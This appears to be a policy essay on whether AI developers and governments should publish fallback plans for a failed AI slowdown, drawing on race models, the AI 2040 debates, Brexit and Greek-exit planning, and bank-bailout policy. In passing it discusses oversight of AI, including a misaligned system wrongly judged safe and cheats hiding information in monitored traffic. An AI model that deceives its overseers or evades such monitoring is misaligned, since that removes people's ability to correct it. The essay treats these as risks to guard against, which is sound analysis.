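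| Capabilities of the two teams | Risk if neither knows any capability | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and 1.2 | 0% | 25% | 70% |
| 1.9 and 0.4 | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| Average over all possible pairs | 0% | 33% | 42% |

When the teams are far apart, knowing this makes the race safer, because the leader can take every precaution and still win. When they are close, knowing this makes the race much more dangerous. In this example, the added danger in close races outweighs the added safety in the others, so the average risk rises as the teams learn more.

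The result depends on how hostile the teams are and how much capability matters. If the enmity falls to 0.5 and the maximum capability to 1, the average risk is 56% when each team knows only its own capability and 42% when each also knows the other's. The risk is still lowest when neither team knows any capability, including its own, but it is hard to see how a real company could be that ignorant. Armstrong and colleagues reply that AI developers were close to this position in 2013, since they knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. That is much less true of today's leading companies.

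Another strong assumption is that the team with the highest score always wins. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) instead made the chance of winning depend on how decisive a small lead is. For example, a state whose score is 0.3 higher than its rival's wins 57% of the time when their measure of decisiveness is 1, and more than 99% of the time when it is 20. They found that public knowledge of capabilities is less risky than private knowledge unless the race is highly decisive. When luck matters a lot, a state that learns it is only just ahead gains little by cutting safety, and states that learn they are far apart still compete less.

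Emery-Xu and colleagues give the first atomic bomb as an example of how ignorance about a rival can be harmful. The American government didn't know how far Germany had got with its own bomb, and Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail. In that case, accurate information about a rival might have slowed a dangerous project.

So the two models differ mostly in how much a small lead is worth. Kokotajlo and his colleagues believe that a lead of a few months could be decisive, which is close to the conditions under which publishing capabilities does harm. Their main plan would still make all AI research public, which is consistent because the plan also bans the race and lets inspectors verify the ban. In both models, the race goes ahead whatever the teams know. Someone who shares their view of small leads should therefore be more careful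 about publishing a fallback for a world where the race continues, and could reasonably leave out exact lead times.

### Learning what a rival intends

A fallback plan mostly reveals what its author would do, whereas these models are about rivals learning what each other can do. Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote the 2013 model, drew a related distinction in a 2017 paper on openness in AI development. He thought openness about safety techniques and goals was probably good in both the short and the long run, but that openness about source code, scientific results and perhaps capabilities could do harm later by narrowing the gap between competitors. The winner might then have no time for any precaution that caused a delay.

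On Bostrom's view, most of Greenblatt's ladder is fairly safe to publish because it consists of priorities and advice about safety. Plan B in *AI 2040* is a harder case because it reveals hostile intentions, whereas Bostrom was thinking mainly of what developers wanted their AI to achieve. A government's promise to hold rivals back gives them more reason to race, unlike a developer's promise to share the benefits of AI, which gives them less.

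The 2013 model includes enmity, so it can give a rough estimate of how much this could matter. With two teams and a maximum capability of 2, raising the enmity from 0.5 to 1 increases the average risk of disaster from 19% to 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and from 23% to 42% if both teams know both capabilities. In this example, doubling the enmity adds more risk than revealing both capabilities, which adds 4 percentage points at the lower enmity and 8 at the higher one.

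A plan that convinced rivals they would share in the benefits could reduce the risk by the same amounts. *AI 2040* contains both kinds of message. Its main plan lets Chinese companies reach the frontier and its Plan B tries to stop them, so Chinese officials can quote whichever suits them.

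## What is gained by preparing in the open?

Once a plan is published, both rivals and people who want it to work can search it for weak points. *AI 2040* is a good test of how much the second group contributes, because its authors asked for criticism, received a lot and answered much of it in public.

### What readers found in AI 2040

The main plan in *AI 2040* would require AI companies to publish their research methods but not their finished models. Readers objected that a newly published method might make already downloadable models much more dangerous. They also doubted that publication would slow research as much as the authors hoped, since a company would still gain from being first. One author conceded in a podcast that regulators would have to do most of the slowing. In the discussion under *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, another wrote that full transparency was "NOT a load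 bearing part" of the plan. The same author admitted that a passage about letting outsiders inspect training data was misleading, because most of the data would stay in a closed database.

The authors conceded less about covert projects. One reader couldn't see why a secret Chinese project would need more than ten years to finish work that an open race would complete in about one. The authors replied that the project would have too few chips. In the scenario, it has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s, a common AI chip. The world has about 200 million and uses half of them for AI research, so the secret project would have about one two-hundredth of the computing power of everyone else's research.

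That answer fails if somebody finds a design that needs very little computing power. In the comments on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a defender of the model replied that such leaps have been rare and saw no reason to expect more of them under the plan. Another reader pointed out a gap in the argument that a covert project wasn't worth attempting because it had less than a 10% chance of winning. China might sign the deal and cheat anyway, since the deal would slow America down even if the secret project failed.

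One reader may have improved on the plan for chips by suggesting that both countries destroy many of their AI chips, along with the factories and machines that make advanced ones. The reader guessed that if the deal then collapsed, it would take 10 to 20 years to rebuild the industry and train leading models again. One author thought this might be as good as the original plan or better, but worried that a hidden stock of 100,000 chips would matter more if few others existed.

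The political objections were harder to settle. Friedman cited the authors' own figures against the plan. Their individual estimates of the chance that Plan A would happen ranged from 3 to 15%, and they put the chance that the agreement would collapse or be badly weakened within ten years at about 48%. He argued that the scenario gives each country the other's strengths, with America suddenly able to direct its industry as China does and China becoming as open to auditors as America. He would start with narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that either side could reverse.

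The blogger 1a3orn pointed out that the two governments could wreck each other's data centres but would have no agreed procedure for settling a dispute first. In the scenario, the president and Xi Jinping yell at each other until they reach a bargain. The AI Futures Project replied that even this would be better than the present situation, and invited 1a3orn to propose something better. It was more flexible about privacy, and said the plan would still work if companies were allowed to release advanced models for anyone to download and kept no record of a much larger share of what people ask their AI systems.

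The angriest exchange was with Séb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind. Krier thought the plan amounted to central planning and fixed too much in advance. Kokotajlo's team answered that the companies would stay private and that the plan would allow ten more years for trial and error. On smaller points, they conceded that they didn't much like their own proposal for a tax on AI persuasion and wished they had separated their predictions from their recommendations. But they accused Krier of misrepresenting them, and a reader who counted 16 disputed quotations thought some were ordinary disagreements rather than misrepresentations. Authors may concede less when defending a plan in public than they would in private.

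### The Checklist

Companies' plans can also benefit from openness. In late 2022 Rob Bensinger of MIRI challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to publish theirs, as OpenAI had just done. Yudkowsky's impression was that neither Anthropic nor DeepMind had a plan. MIRI disagreed with OpenAI's plan but was glad to see it, because writing a plan down forces an organisation to put its crucial assumptions in one place, where people can notice when they conflict.

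In 2024 Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, published "The Checklist", a list of what a company would have to get right before, during and after building AI that could transform the world. Greenblatt's reply made two main criticisms, the first about theft. In Bowman's plan, the company would at one stage be able to stop all but the most sophisticated attacks by states. Greenblatt thought that by then AI might be making AI researchers more than five times as productive, and that a model capable of this needed protection from the most sophisticated attacks too. Bowman himself expected such models to become some of the most sought-after resources in history.

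Greenblatt's other criticism was that the plan had no clear ending. He wanted it to say when the company's job would be done and to argue that the world would then be in an acceptable state. As he read it, Bowman's company would solve alignment perfectly and then leave the big decisions to the government. Greenblatt saw no concrete research programme likely to produce a perfect solution, and he feared that the government would go straight on to build far more intelligent systems. He preferred to stop at AI about as capable as the best human experts, make it trustworthy enough to take over the research, and give it at least three years before anyone had to build anything much smarter.

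Someone then asked Greenblatt how he would make even those systems trustworthy. "Honestly, we don't have amazing proposals here," he replied, adding that most realistic plans have a gap at least as large. The exchange showed that neither he nor Bowman had the answer, which a reader might have missed after seeing only Bowman's plan or only Greenblatt's criticism of it. But it doesn't seem to have settled the security question, since Anthropic still didn't promise protection against theft by leading states in its 2026 policy.

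### Would a private review have found the same mistakes?

Critics often read carelessly. One person who posted a long objection to *AI 2040* admitted that they had only skimmed it and couldn't resist the "rhetorical advantage" of replying quickly. A commenter on Bensinger's post thought it unrealistic to expect online forums to review difficult work seriously, because that takes a lot of time and dedication. So it might be better to pay a few good critics to read a draft in private.

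The AI Futures Project also hired a consultant, who found some of the most serious faults in *AI 2040* before it came out. The consultant thought the scenario hands power to AI systems far too quickly, and advised removing every date after the deal because many people would hear only that cautious experts want AI in charge by 2040. The project accepted some suggestions but kept the dates and the title. It then asked the consultant to publish the remaining criticisms alongside the scenario so readers could judge them.

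In a smaller but clearer case, public criticism got the authors to act on a point they had already heard in private. Before publication, Dan Hendrycks told them that their threat to destroy data centres was closely related to his own deterrence strategy, MAIM. They published without mentioning it, and apologised and promised a footnote only after he complained in public.

A large number of readers can also make up for most of them being careless. Suppose a careful reader has a 2% chance of spotting a particular flaw. Thirty careful reviewers would together have a 45% chance of finding it. If 10,000 people see the published plan and only one in a hundred reads it carefully, those 100 would have an 87% chance. But somebody still has to recognise the good objection. If the careless readers post 500 bad objections and the plan's writers have time to consider only 50, they will probably miss the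 good one.

People like Mowshowitz help by sorting the comments. After listing the ten main objections to Plan A in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, he was surprised to find that many of the responses he had collected fitted none of them. This suggests that a small panel would have missed many of these responses, though they may not be good objections.

Private review can also discourage criticism when the plan belongs to somebody else. Readers told Bensinger that he should have shown his post to the companies first, since they might have had plans he didn't know about. Another commenter objected that having to check with organisations doubles or triples the effort of criticising them, and had already kept important criticism from appearing. It is probably best to review privately for errors of fact and publicly for everything else.

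### Being ready for a crisis

Greenblatt's reply to Bowman supports Alexander's view that governments in a crisis use whatever plan is ready. Greenblatt argued that officials will need help deciding what to do and will probably ask the people who are already writing plans. One of his readers was less sure, and expected officials to listen to people who know little about AI but have worked with the national security agencies for years.

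The argument is strongest for a treaty, because it takes so long to prepare. Alexander estimates that the technology for monitoring data centres needs another one to two years. If an alarming demonstration of what AI can do held leaders' attention for only six months, engineers would have to start 6 to 18 months before it happened to finish in time. Diplomats would also need a draft by then.

The clearest recent example is only partly encouraging. In June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, a safeguarded successor to Mythos, which had found thousands of unknown software flaws. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the US Commerce Department used an export-control directive to order Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 within days of its release. The government used a legal power it already had, but that power was designed to keep technology away from foreigners. The AI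 Futures Project complained in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* that when the government uses this power, the public can't see how it decided or whether the model was more dangerous than its competitors.

A minister therefore can't put a published plan into effect by signing it, as they could an export-control directive. Somebody has to turn the plan into a bill, find an agency to enforce it and persuade a legislature, which may take too long in a crisis. Companies have adopted published proposals more readily. METR described responsible scaling policies in 2023, and within a few years about a dozen companies had one. But these policies committed them to much less than a treaty would, and the companies adopted them without a crisis. There is no clear case yet of a government adopting a published fallback plan in an AI emergency.

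Alexander also suggests using Plan A as a "floor" before any crisis. When a politician proposes to ban data centres, or to weaken safety rules to compete with China, voters can ask where the proposal would lead and whether that would be at least as good as Plan A. They only need to be able to read the plan to make this comparison.

### Grading the companies

Outsiders can grade a company's plans once it has published them. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit chaired by Max Tegmark, asked seven experts to assess nine AI companies on 37 indicators, using evidence collected up to June 2026. In this assessment, "existential safety" covers how a company intends to keep very advanced AI under control.

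| Company | Has published a safety framework | Grade for safety framework | Grade for existential safety | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | B− | D+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | C+ | D+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | C | D | C |
| Meta | Yes | C− | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | No | D− | F | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | D− | F | D− |
| xAI | Yes | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | No | F | F | F |
| Mistral | No | F | F | F |

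The Future of Life Institute could identify specific problems at the leading companies because those companies had published so much. OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group. It is unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement. xAI has thresholds for dangerous abilities but no procedure linking them to release decisions. The institute could say little about companies with no framework except that they should publish one.

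The experts could also compare new promises with old ones, and they found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause. This finding became the headline of an Axios article, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The institute also noted that none of the companies' newer statements in favour of a coordinated pause specified what would trigger the pause, what would end it or who would decide. If a fallback plan had a definite trigger, graders could check whether the company followed it.

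It is much less clear that grading makes companies behave better. Four of the companies retreated from their promises even though this was the fourth edition of the index. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth with the help of a more detailed framework, but approaching legal deadlines in the United States and Europe may have mattered more to Meta than the grade did. xAI fell from fourth to seventh and, for the first time, didn't return the institute's questionnaire.

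Grading can penalise candour. OpenAI was the only company to disclose when outside testing took place relative to its own use of a model, and the experts criticised it after it admitted that the testers finished only once its staff had been using the model widely for some time. Other companies may do the same or worse but escape criticism because they haven't disclosed it. The institute relies mainly on public information and must assume official reports are truthful, so its grades partly measure how well a company describes itself. Tegmark is also a campaigner, who told Axios' readers that the companies were "sprinting toward a cliff", though the institute left the grading to the outside experts.

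### The case against building AI in secret

In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, Kokotajlo argued for much closer scrutiny. He used AGI to mean AI at least as good as the best people at every intellectual task. He guessed that companies typically announced a new capability three to nine months after they had it, and he expected them to hide AGI for longer because they would fear a public backlash and their rivals.

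Only a few dozen people would then be responsible for checking whether the system was trustworthy. An equally small group of executives and officials would decide which of those people's worries to take seriously, and would have strong incentives to believe that all was well. Kokotajlo thought the most likely result was a misaligned system that they wrongly believed to be safe. If the system turned out to be safe, the same few people would have unprecedented power over everyone else.

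He proposed that companies publish their argument that a system is safe, let their employees criticise it freely, and give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model still in use inside the company. He estimated that openness would bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to the problem. The researchers' independence matters more than the exact multiple, because they don't lose their jobs or bonuses if they find that a system isn't safe yet.

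Kokotajlo used to think that announcing progress would make rivals race harder. He changed his mind because he now believes they will race about as hard as they can anyway, and he expects China to find out about progress regardless of what the American public is told. He points out that the Manhattan Project kept the atomic bomb secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. One reader replied that American companies probably don't spy on each other as well as the Soviet Union spied on America, so openness might still speed up a company's domestic rivals. Kokotajlo accepts that some bad actors would learn things sooner, and says he isn't confident about the overall balance of benefits and harms.

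His argument is about developing AI, but it applies especially well to fallback plans. In Plans B and C on Greenblatt's ladder, a few people would decide when the lead had run out and whether the AI was safe enough to continue. They would probably be tired, frightened and under pressure to say yes. If they had published beforehand what evidence they would require, others could see whether they had lowered the standard.

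### Strangers who build matching parts

A verified slowdown would need a register of chips, monitoring devices, trained inspectors and a legal text. Suppose each takes 18 months to prepare. If four teams worked in sequence, each waiting to see what the previous one produced, the whole job would take six years. A public plan that describes what each part must do and how it connects to the others would let the teams work at the same time and finish in 18 months, even if they had never met.

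This only works if the plan is precise. One reader pointed out that *AI 2040* sets a numerical target for monitoring, 99.99% confidence that 99.9% of computing power has been accounted for, which engineers can design equipment to meet. But the scenario has no comparable target for how rarely users should be able to trick an AI system into helping with something dangerous, or for how much information a cheat could hide in the monitored traffic. Two teams working on those problems might each think they had finished, then find that their parts didn't fit together.

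A public plan can also list what is missing. The AI Futures Project keeps a page listing the parts of the verification work that still need people, and Friedman used the project's own assessment to report that work on physical inspection and large-scale monitoring had not started or was behind schedule. He meant this as criticism, but the same information could help an engineer find a useful project.

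So far there is more evidence that people are interested in the plan than that they have finished any parts of it. Alexander wrote in *Introducing Plan A* that he had recently recommended grants to organisations developing the monitoring technology, but he helped write the scenario, so this doesn't show interest from outsiders. Somebody else turned the scenario into a comic. A public plan can also bring together people who want to build different things. In *What's the plan for Plan A legislation*, a reader tried to get people to work on turning the scenario's recommendations into law, but another reader found the plan's handover to AI abhorrent and wanted to use the growing political momentum for a shutdown instead.

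Without a published plan, outside researchers can hardly begin work to support it. *AISN #79*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), reported in August 2026 that the White House had announced a framework for evaluating the most advanced AI but was not releasing it publicly. The framework may leave the government well prepared, but a university laboratory that wanted to develop tests to fit it would have to guess what it contained.

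## Can a fallback be kept secret, or published only in part?

Governments often keep fallback plans secret, or refuse to make them, because they fear what people would infer. Several European governments and central banks did so between 2011 and 2019, and later inquiries, leaks and interviews revealed much of the harm this did them.

### Britain and the Leave vote

Before the June 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, the British government told its departments not to plan for a Leave vote. Only the Treasury and the Bank of England prepared, and only for the immediate shock to financial markets. Two weeks after the vote, Foreign Secretary Philip Hammond told MPs that this "wasn't an oversight", as Foster (2016) reported in *Lack of Whitehall Brexit planning "not an oversight"*. Hammond thought that if departments had studied the consequences and the work had leaked, voters would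 have seen it as interference in the campaign.

He expected critics to accuse the government of frightening people into voting Remain. *Officials were ready for Brexit in the past* (Aqui, 2019) mentions the opposite fear, that leaked plans would seem to support the Eurosceptics' claims, presumably by making departure look practical. So the government could not be sure which way a leak would push voters.

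In *Equipping the Government for Brexit* (2016), the House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee called the decision not to plan for a Leave vote "gross negligence". According to Foster's *Brexit* (2016), the committee thought the lack of planning had increased uncertainty at home and abroad and made the new government's task much harder. A second committee said ministers had a "constitutional and public obligation" to prepare for both results. It also learned that some officials had done some planning anyway, as Civil Service World's *PACAC* reports, so the government had run some risk of a leak without getting a proper plan. In its *Government Response to the Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee Report* (2017), the UK government still refused to accept that it should have planned for either outcome.

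The committees could not show that a plan would have led to a better departure. Aqui points out that research on whether planning improves results is mixed. But she also describes how Harold Wilson's government planned extensively for losing the 1975 referendum on the same question. Officials realised that leaving might make allies doubt Britain's other commitments, and because they were planning early, they could calmly draft a statement to Parliament reaffirming its membership of NATO.

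Crispin Blunt, who chaired the Foreign Affairs Committee, reminded Hammond that civil servants prepare for different results at every election and that "none of that stuff ever leaks". A leak of those plans would also do little harm, because everyone knows that civil servants make them. In 2017 Blunt's committee warned the government not to repeat its mistake by failing to plan for leaving the EU without a deal. Regulation Tomorrow (2017) quotes the committee's view that planning was all the more urgent if ministers meant their threat to walk away from a bad deal. It is hard to believe a threat to use a fallback that nobody has prepared.

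The Bank of England did prepare for Britain leaving the EU, and tried to hide it. In May 2015 a few senior staff began Project Bookend, a study of the economic risks. Under a plan set out in an internal email, the official in charge would tell his team only that he was working on European economics. The Bank's head of press then accidentally sent the email to the *Guardian*, according to The Independent's *Bank of England's EU exit strategy leaked to national newspaper*. The opposition Labour Party complained of "secrecy and concealment", as Channel 4 News reported in *Email blunder reveals secret Bank Brexit study* (2015). The Bank of England (2015) replied that the study should surprise nobody. If so, the Bank had little reason to hide the study's existence, and the cover story probably embarrassed it more than the study did.

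The Bank had handled the Scottish independence referendum better the year before. Its governor, Mark Carney, said before the vote that it had contingency plans whatever the result, according to the BBC's *Bank of England gives 'reassurance' on Scottish independence vote*, but he didn't describe them. After Scotland voted to stay, the Bank published their main elements, Central Banking's *BoE lifts lid on Scottish independence contingency plan* reported. Voters knew beforehand that the Bank had prepared, and critics could judge its work once it was no longer sensitive.

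### Plan Z and the cost of a leak

The officials who planned for Greece to leave the euro had a much better reason for secrecy. If Greeks had learned that they were getting a new currency, which would probably lose at least half its value, they would have rushed to withdraw their euros. The banks would have collapsed, and Greece would have needed a new currency to reopen them. Even rumours did damage. In May 2011 the euro fell after news got out of a secret ministerial meeting on Greece, according to The Local's *Eurozone fury unleashed over German Greek leaks* (2011).

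*Inside Europe's Plan Z* (Spiegel, 2014) found that Jean-Claude Trichet, who led the European Central Bank until November 2011, banned any discussion of a Greek exit from the euro. In November 2011, the leaders of Germany and France pressed Greece to hold a referendum on staying in the euro, although nobody had planned for a vote to leave.

Work on a plan began in earnest in January 2012. About two dozen officials took part, and one told Spiegel that they never emailed each other about it. They left out Greek officials for fear of leaks, although Greeks would have had to carry out much of the plan. Angela Merkel, the German chancellor, asked whether a plan existed but declined to look at it. Her officials worried that the German parliament could demand the plan if they had it in writing.

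On 15 June 2012, two days before an election, Greeks withdrew more than €3 billion, and at that rate the country would have run out of banknotes within a day or two. But the parties that accepted Europe's terms formed a government, and nobody had to use the plan. It stayed secret until Spiegel reported on it in May 2014, after the immediate danger had passed. When a new crisis came in 2015, a team of ten updated the plan. According to Dendrinou and Varvitsioti, two journalists who wrote a book about the crisis, the plan's cover name changed from "Croatia's Accession to the European Union" to one about Albania, because Croatia had since joined. Protothema's *Sto Xiliosto* (2026), an account of a television documentary, describes one of the planners pulling the file out of his cellar.

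Whether secret preparation is worth the risk depends on how likely a leak is. Suppose a Greek exit would cost 100 without a plan and 60 with one. The chance of an exit is 10% if there is no plan or the plan stays secret, and 30% if the plan leaks. The expected cost is then 10 without a plan, 6 with a secret plan and 18 with a leaked one, so preparing is worthwhile if the chance of a leak is below one in three. If each person who knows has a 1% chance of leaking the plan, the chance of a leak is 21% with 24 people, so the planners were right to go ahead. With 200 people it is 87%, and it would be better to have no plan.

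An AI treaty is less fragile than a bank, because officials who lose faith in it do so over months and can change their minds again. It is also much less likely to succeed. If a treaty has a 20% chance of success, and failure does the same 100 units of harm without a fallback plan or 60 with one, then having no plan leads to 80 units of harm on average. A plan that leaked and destroyed every hope of a treaty would lead to 60. The Greek case is therefore a poor argument against preparing a fallback for AI, but a good argument for limiting how many people know about it if a leak would be dangerous.

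### Who needs to read the plan

In August 2019 the *Sunday Times* published leaked papers from Operation Yellowhammer, the British government's preparations for leaving the EU without a deal. Prime Minister Boris Johnson's team said somebody had leaked them to frustrate his negotiations, according to The Week's *Operation Yellowhammer*. Parliament then forced the government to release the planning assumptions, which included delays to medicines and higher food prices, CNN reported in *UK government releases no-deal Brexit paper* (2019).

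The official text was almost identical to the leaked one, apart from its heading. The journalist who had obtained the leak said her copy was labelled a "base scenario", whereas the government now called it a "reasonable worst case", according to The New World's *Government releases six-page summary of Operation Yellowhammer documentation*. "Base scenario" sounds like what the government expects. In the UK government's *Yellowhammer Factsheet* (2019), officials insisted that the papers had always described a worst case, and that "base scenario" meant only basic facts such as the date of departure. They may well have been right, but by then the papers had been in the news for weeks. An author who wants readers to know how likely a fallback is, or how it ranks against the main plan, should say so on the first page of every copy, including the secret ones.

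Michael Gove, the minister in charge of the preparations, made the best case for confidentiality. In *Operation Yellowhammer* (Gove, 2019), a letter to the MP who had demanded the papers, he argued that officials need privacy to give ministers frank advice. He added that the government had already published about 750 communications on leaving without a deal, including over 100 technical notices on how to prepare.

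Yet the papers predicted that 50 to 85% of lorries crossing the Channel might not be ready for French customs. Officials could not fix that without the lorry companies. MPs found that the environment department's non-disclosure agreements had left smaller food and chemical firms "unaware and ill-prepared", according to PoliticsHome's *Ministers' 'excessive secrecy' has blocked food and chemical firms' Brexit preparations*. The National Audit Office, which checks government spending, later criticised an "instinct for secrecy" in the department that ran the negotiations (The Week's *'Instinct for secrecy'*). The audit office's advice in *Learning for government from EU Exit preparations* included planning ahead for several outcomes.

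Secrecy therefore suits a fallback that a few officials can carry out alone, such as an order to close the banks, but it would work poorly for most AI fallbacks. A procedure for halting dangerous training runs would involve data-centre operators, chip companies and inspectors in several countries, and each would need to have read its part.

### Keeping banks guessing

Central banks have to manage both moral hazard and panic. A bank will gamble if it is sure of a rescue, and its depositors will run at the first bad news if they are sure no rescue is coming. Many central banks have responded with "constructive ambiguity", which means they don't announce in advance which banks they would save.

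Let r be the probability that people assign to a rescue. A safe investment earns the bank 3. A risky one earns 10 half the time, and the other half of the time the bank fails, which costs its owners 10 without a rescue and nothing with one. The risky investment therefore earns 5r on average, so the bank prefers the safe one if r is below 60%. A depositor earns 1.2 in interest but sees a 20% chance that the bank fails, which would cost the depositor 10 unless there is a rescue. Leaving the money in the bank is worthwhile if r is above 40%. So if people believe the chance of a rescue is between 40% and 60%, the bank invests safely and the depositor leaves the money in.

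Formal models reach a similar result. Freixas (1999), in *Optimal bail out policy, conditionality and constructive ambiguity*, found that a central bank should often rescue only some of the banks that qualify, in effect at random, but should always rescue a bank whose collapse would do enough damage. *A dynamic analysis of bank bailouts and constructive ambiguity* also favours leaving rescue uncertain, because a promise never to rescue any bank would be too costly to keep and nobody would believe it.

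One problem with an uncertain policy is that people make different guesses about it. If the bank's managers believe that r is 70% and its depositors believe that it is 30%, the managers gamble and the depositors rush to withdraw their money. Vinogradov (2010) suggested that uncertainty about how governments would treat failing banks helps to explain why money was not flowing easily through the banking system in 2009. Another criticism is that the ambiguity was mostly pretence. The consultancy FedFin argues that markets always trusted the US Federal Reserve to step in, and that it always did.

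After the 2008 crisis, governments tried to replace the guessing with plans. American law requires the largest banks to write "living wills", which explain how they could go through bankruptcy without a public rescue. The public part of each plan describes the bank's main businesses and outlines the strategy, while a confidential part gives regulators the operational and financial details. Regulators can also publish their verdict on a plan that the public can't read in full. In 2016 they announced that the plans of five large banks, including JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America, were not credible or would not allow an orderly bankruptcy.

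A published fallback discourages gambling only if people think the government would use it. According to the Niskanen Center's *Bailouts forever*, markets still don't believe that bailouts are over. They have some reason for doubt, because when Credit Suisse was failing in March 2023, the Swiss authorities had a plan for winding it up but arranged a takeover with public guarantees instead.

AI companies in a slowdown would be in a similar position to the banks. A company that expects permission to race as soon as talks fail has a reason to want them to fail. Leaving the policy unclear is risky, because optimistic executives will assume that permission is coming, and nervous foreign governments will assume the same and prepare for a race. It would be safer for a government to state clearly what companies may and may not do if talks fail, and to keep the operational details confidential, as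 bank regulators do.

### Publishing part of an AI fallback

Full publication suits plans like Greenblatt's ladder, because colleagues need to read them and rivals gain little from them. If a plan reveals exact lead times or security weaknesses, its author can publish less in several ways.

One option is to redact the sensitive passages. This lets critics check the rest, but they will wonder what is missing, and a company can use redactions to hide weak arguments as well as secrets such as passwords.

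Another option is to show the full plan only to a government or an auditor. Governments can use details that would be dangerous to publish, but they can't always keep them secret. Merkel's officials feared that the German parliament would demand disclosure, and Johnson's ministers lost a vote on disclosure in the British parliament. An auditor has fewer political enemies, but the public has to trust that the auditor is competent and free to object.

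An author can also publish the triggers without the methods. A government might announce that it would leave an agreement if inspectors lost access to a large data centre for 30 days, without saying what it would do next. Rivals would know which actions to avoid, but not what response to prepare for. Some of them might stay just inside the limit, so the trigger has to work even when rivals know it.

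A company could keep its plan secret and still be held to it by publishing a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the document, and releasing the document later. Anyone could then recompute the code and confirm that the company hadn't rewritten its conditions after the event. This would improve on the Bank of England's approach in Scotland, where the public had to trust that the plans released afterwards were the ones in force before.

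With any of these methods, the author can state that the fallback ranks below the main plan without giving a rival anything useful. One line is enough, such as "We would use this only if talks failed, and we are still working for a treaty." That line is easy to write insincerely, so it will be more convincing if the author can point to money or staff committed to the main plan.

### Redaction in Anthropic's Risk Reports

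The rules for Anthropic's Risk Reports, its regular public assessments of how dangerous its models are, combine several of these methods. Anthropic aims to keep redactions to a minimum, but may remove material for reasons such as legal compliance, intellectual property, public safety and privacy. It must acknowledge each redaction and aims to justify it briefly. At least 200 employees receive the complete report.

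An outside reviewer sees nearly everything, since Anthropic may withhold only what the law forbids it to share or what it must withhold to protect its legal rights. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in the company or close personal ties to its staff. They have 30 days to comment publicly on the reasoning, on whether the redactions were reasonable, and on whether any of the redacted material matters to their disagreements with Anthropic.

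A review like this can make redactions much less suspicious. Suppose 20 of every 100 reports contain a damaging fact. Companies black out the relevant section in 90% of those reports and, for honest reasons, in 30% of the other 80. Then 18 redactions hide a damaging fact and 24 don't, so a reader who sees a redaction should put the chance that it hides one at 43%. If a reviewer would publicly object to 80% of the redactions that hide a damaging fact and to none of the others, that chance falls to 13% when the reviewer doesn't object.

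However, Anthropic guarantees a full review only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and is so heavily redacted that outsiders couldn't judge whether they agreed with its conclusions. "Highly capable" is the same high bar that Anthropic uses in its promises about competitors. A heavily redacted report on a slightly weaker model needs no review unless the trust that helps oversee the company requests one, and that review may be private. Williams and Freund therefore thought that Anthropic would mostly be judging its own work. Anthropic says that no established organisations do such reviews yet, but Williams and Freund reply that a promise to hire some would help to create them.

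The review may also come too late. Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of sending it to its board, so the company may already have acted by the time they comment. It would make more sense to review a fallback plan well before it is triggered. An auditor could then ask how the company would know that talks had failed, and which safeguards it would keep, while there was still time to change the plan.

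### What the law requires

Williams and Freund note that company frameworks helped shape several laws. These laws also divide information between the public and officials. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model. They must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, and these summaries are exempt from public-records requests. Developers may redact trade secrets from what they publish, along with anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

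SB 53 doesn't require a company to say what it would do if a slowdown failed. But it bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and it requires a company that significantly changes its framework to publish the new version, with reasons, within 30 days. A company could therefore plan in secret to drop its published safeguards, but after dropping them it couldn't lawfully hide the change for long.

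New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish their frameworks, with redactions allowed on similar grounds. They must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A similar Illinois law takes effect on the same day. From 2028 it will also require annual independent audits, which no other state requires, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Regular audits would fill part of the gap in Anthropic's own rules, because they would happen whether or not the company decided that its report was heavily redacted.

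The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI relies more on officials. Companies that sign it give the EU's AI Office their full safety framework and a report on each of their most capable models. They have to publish only summaries of these documents, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks. They may leave out of the summaries anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. So officials may learn a good deal about a company's plans that citizens and rival companies never see.

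### A company's plan and a campaign group's treaty

Suppose an AI company that publicly supports a slowdown has a plan for continuing if the slowdown fails. Suppose also that a campaign group that wants a complete ban on frontier AI development has drafted a weaker treaty as its second choice. The figures below are invented to show how the same questions can lead to different decisions.

| | Company's plan to continue | Campaign group's second-choice treaty |
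|---|---|---|
| Main audience | Rivals, regulators and its own staff | Officials, donors and allied campaigners |
| What officials believe beforehand | 90% sure that the company would continue | 5% sure that the group would accept less than a ban |
| Most sensitive content | Lead times, security weaknesses and safeguards it might drop | The least that the group would settle for |
| People who know | 300 staff | 15 staff, then 20 officials |
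| Chance of a leak | 78% | 7%, rising to 67% |

The company's announcement would hardly surprise officials, because those who are already 90% sure that the company would continue can become only 10 points surer. Publishing the details would be riskier, because a rival could use the lead times and a thief could use the security weaknesses. If 300 employees know the plan and each has a 0.5% chance of leaking it, the chance that it leaks is 78%. If the company puts the dangerous details in an annex that only ten of them see, the chance that the annex leaks is about 5%.

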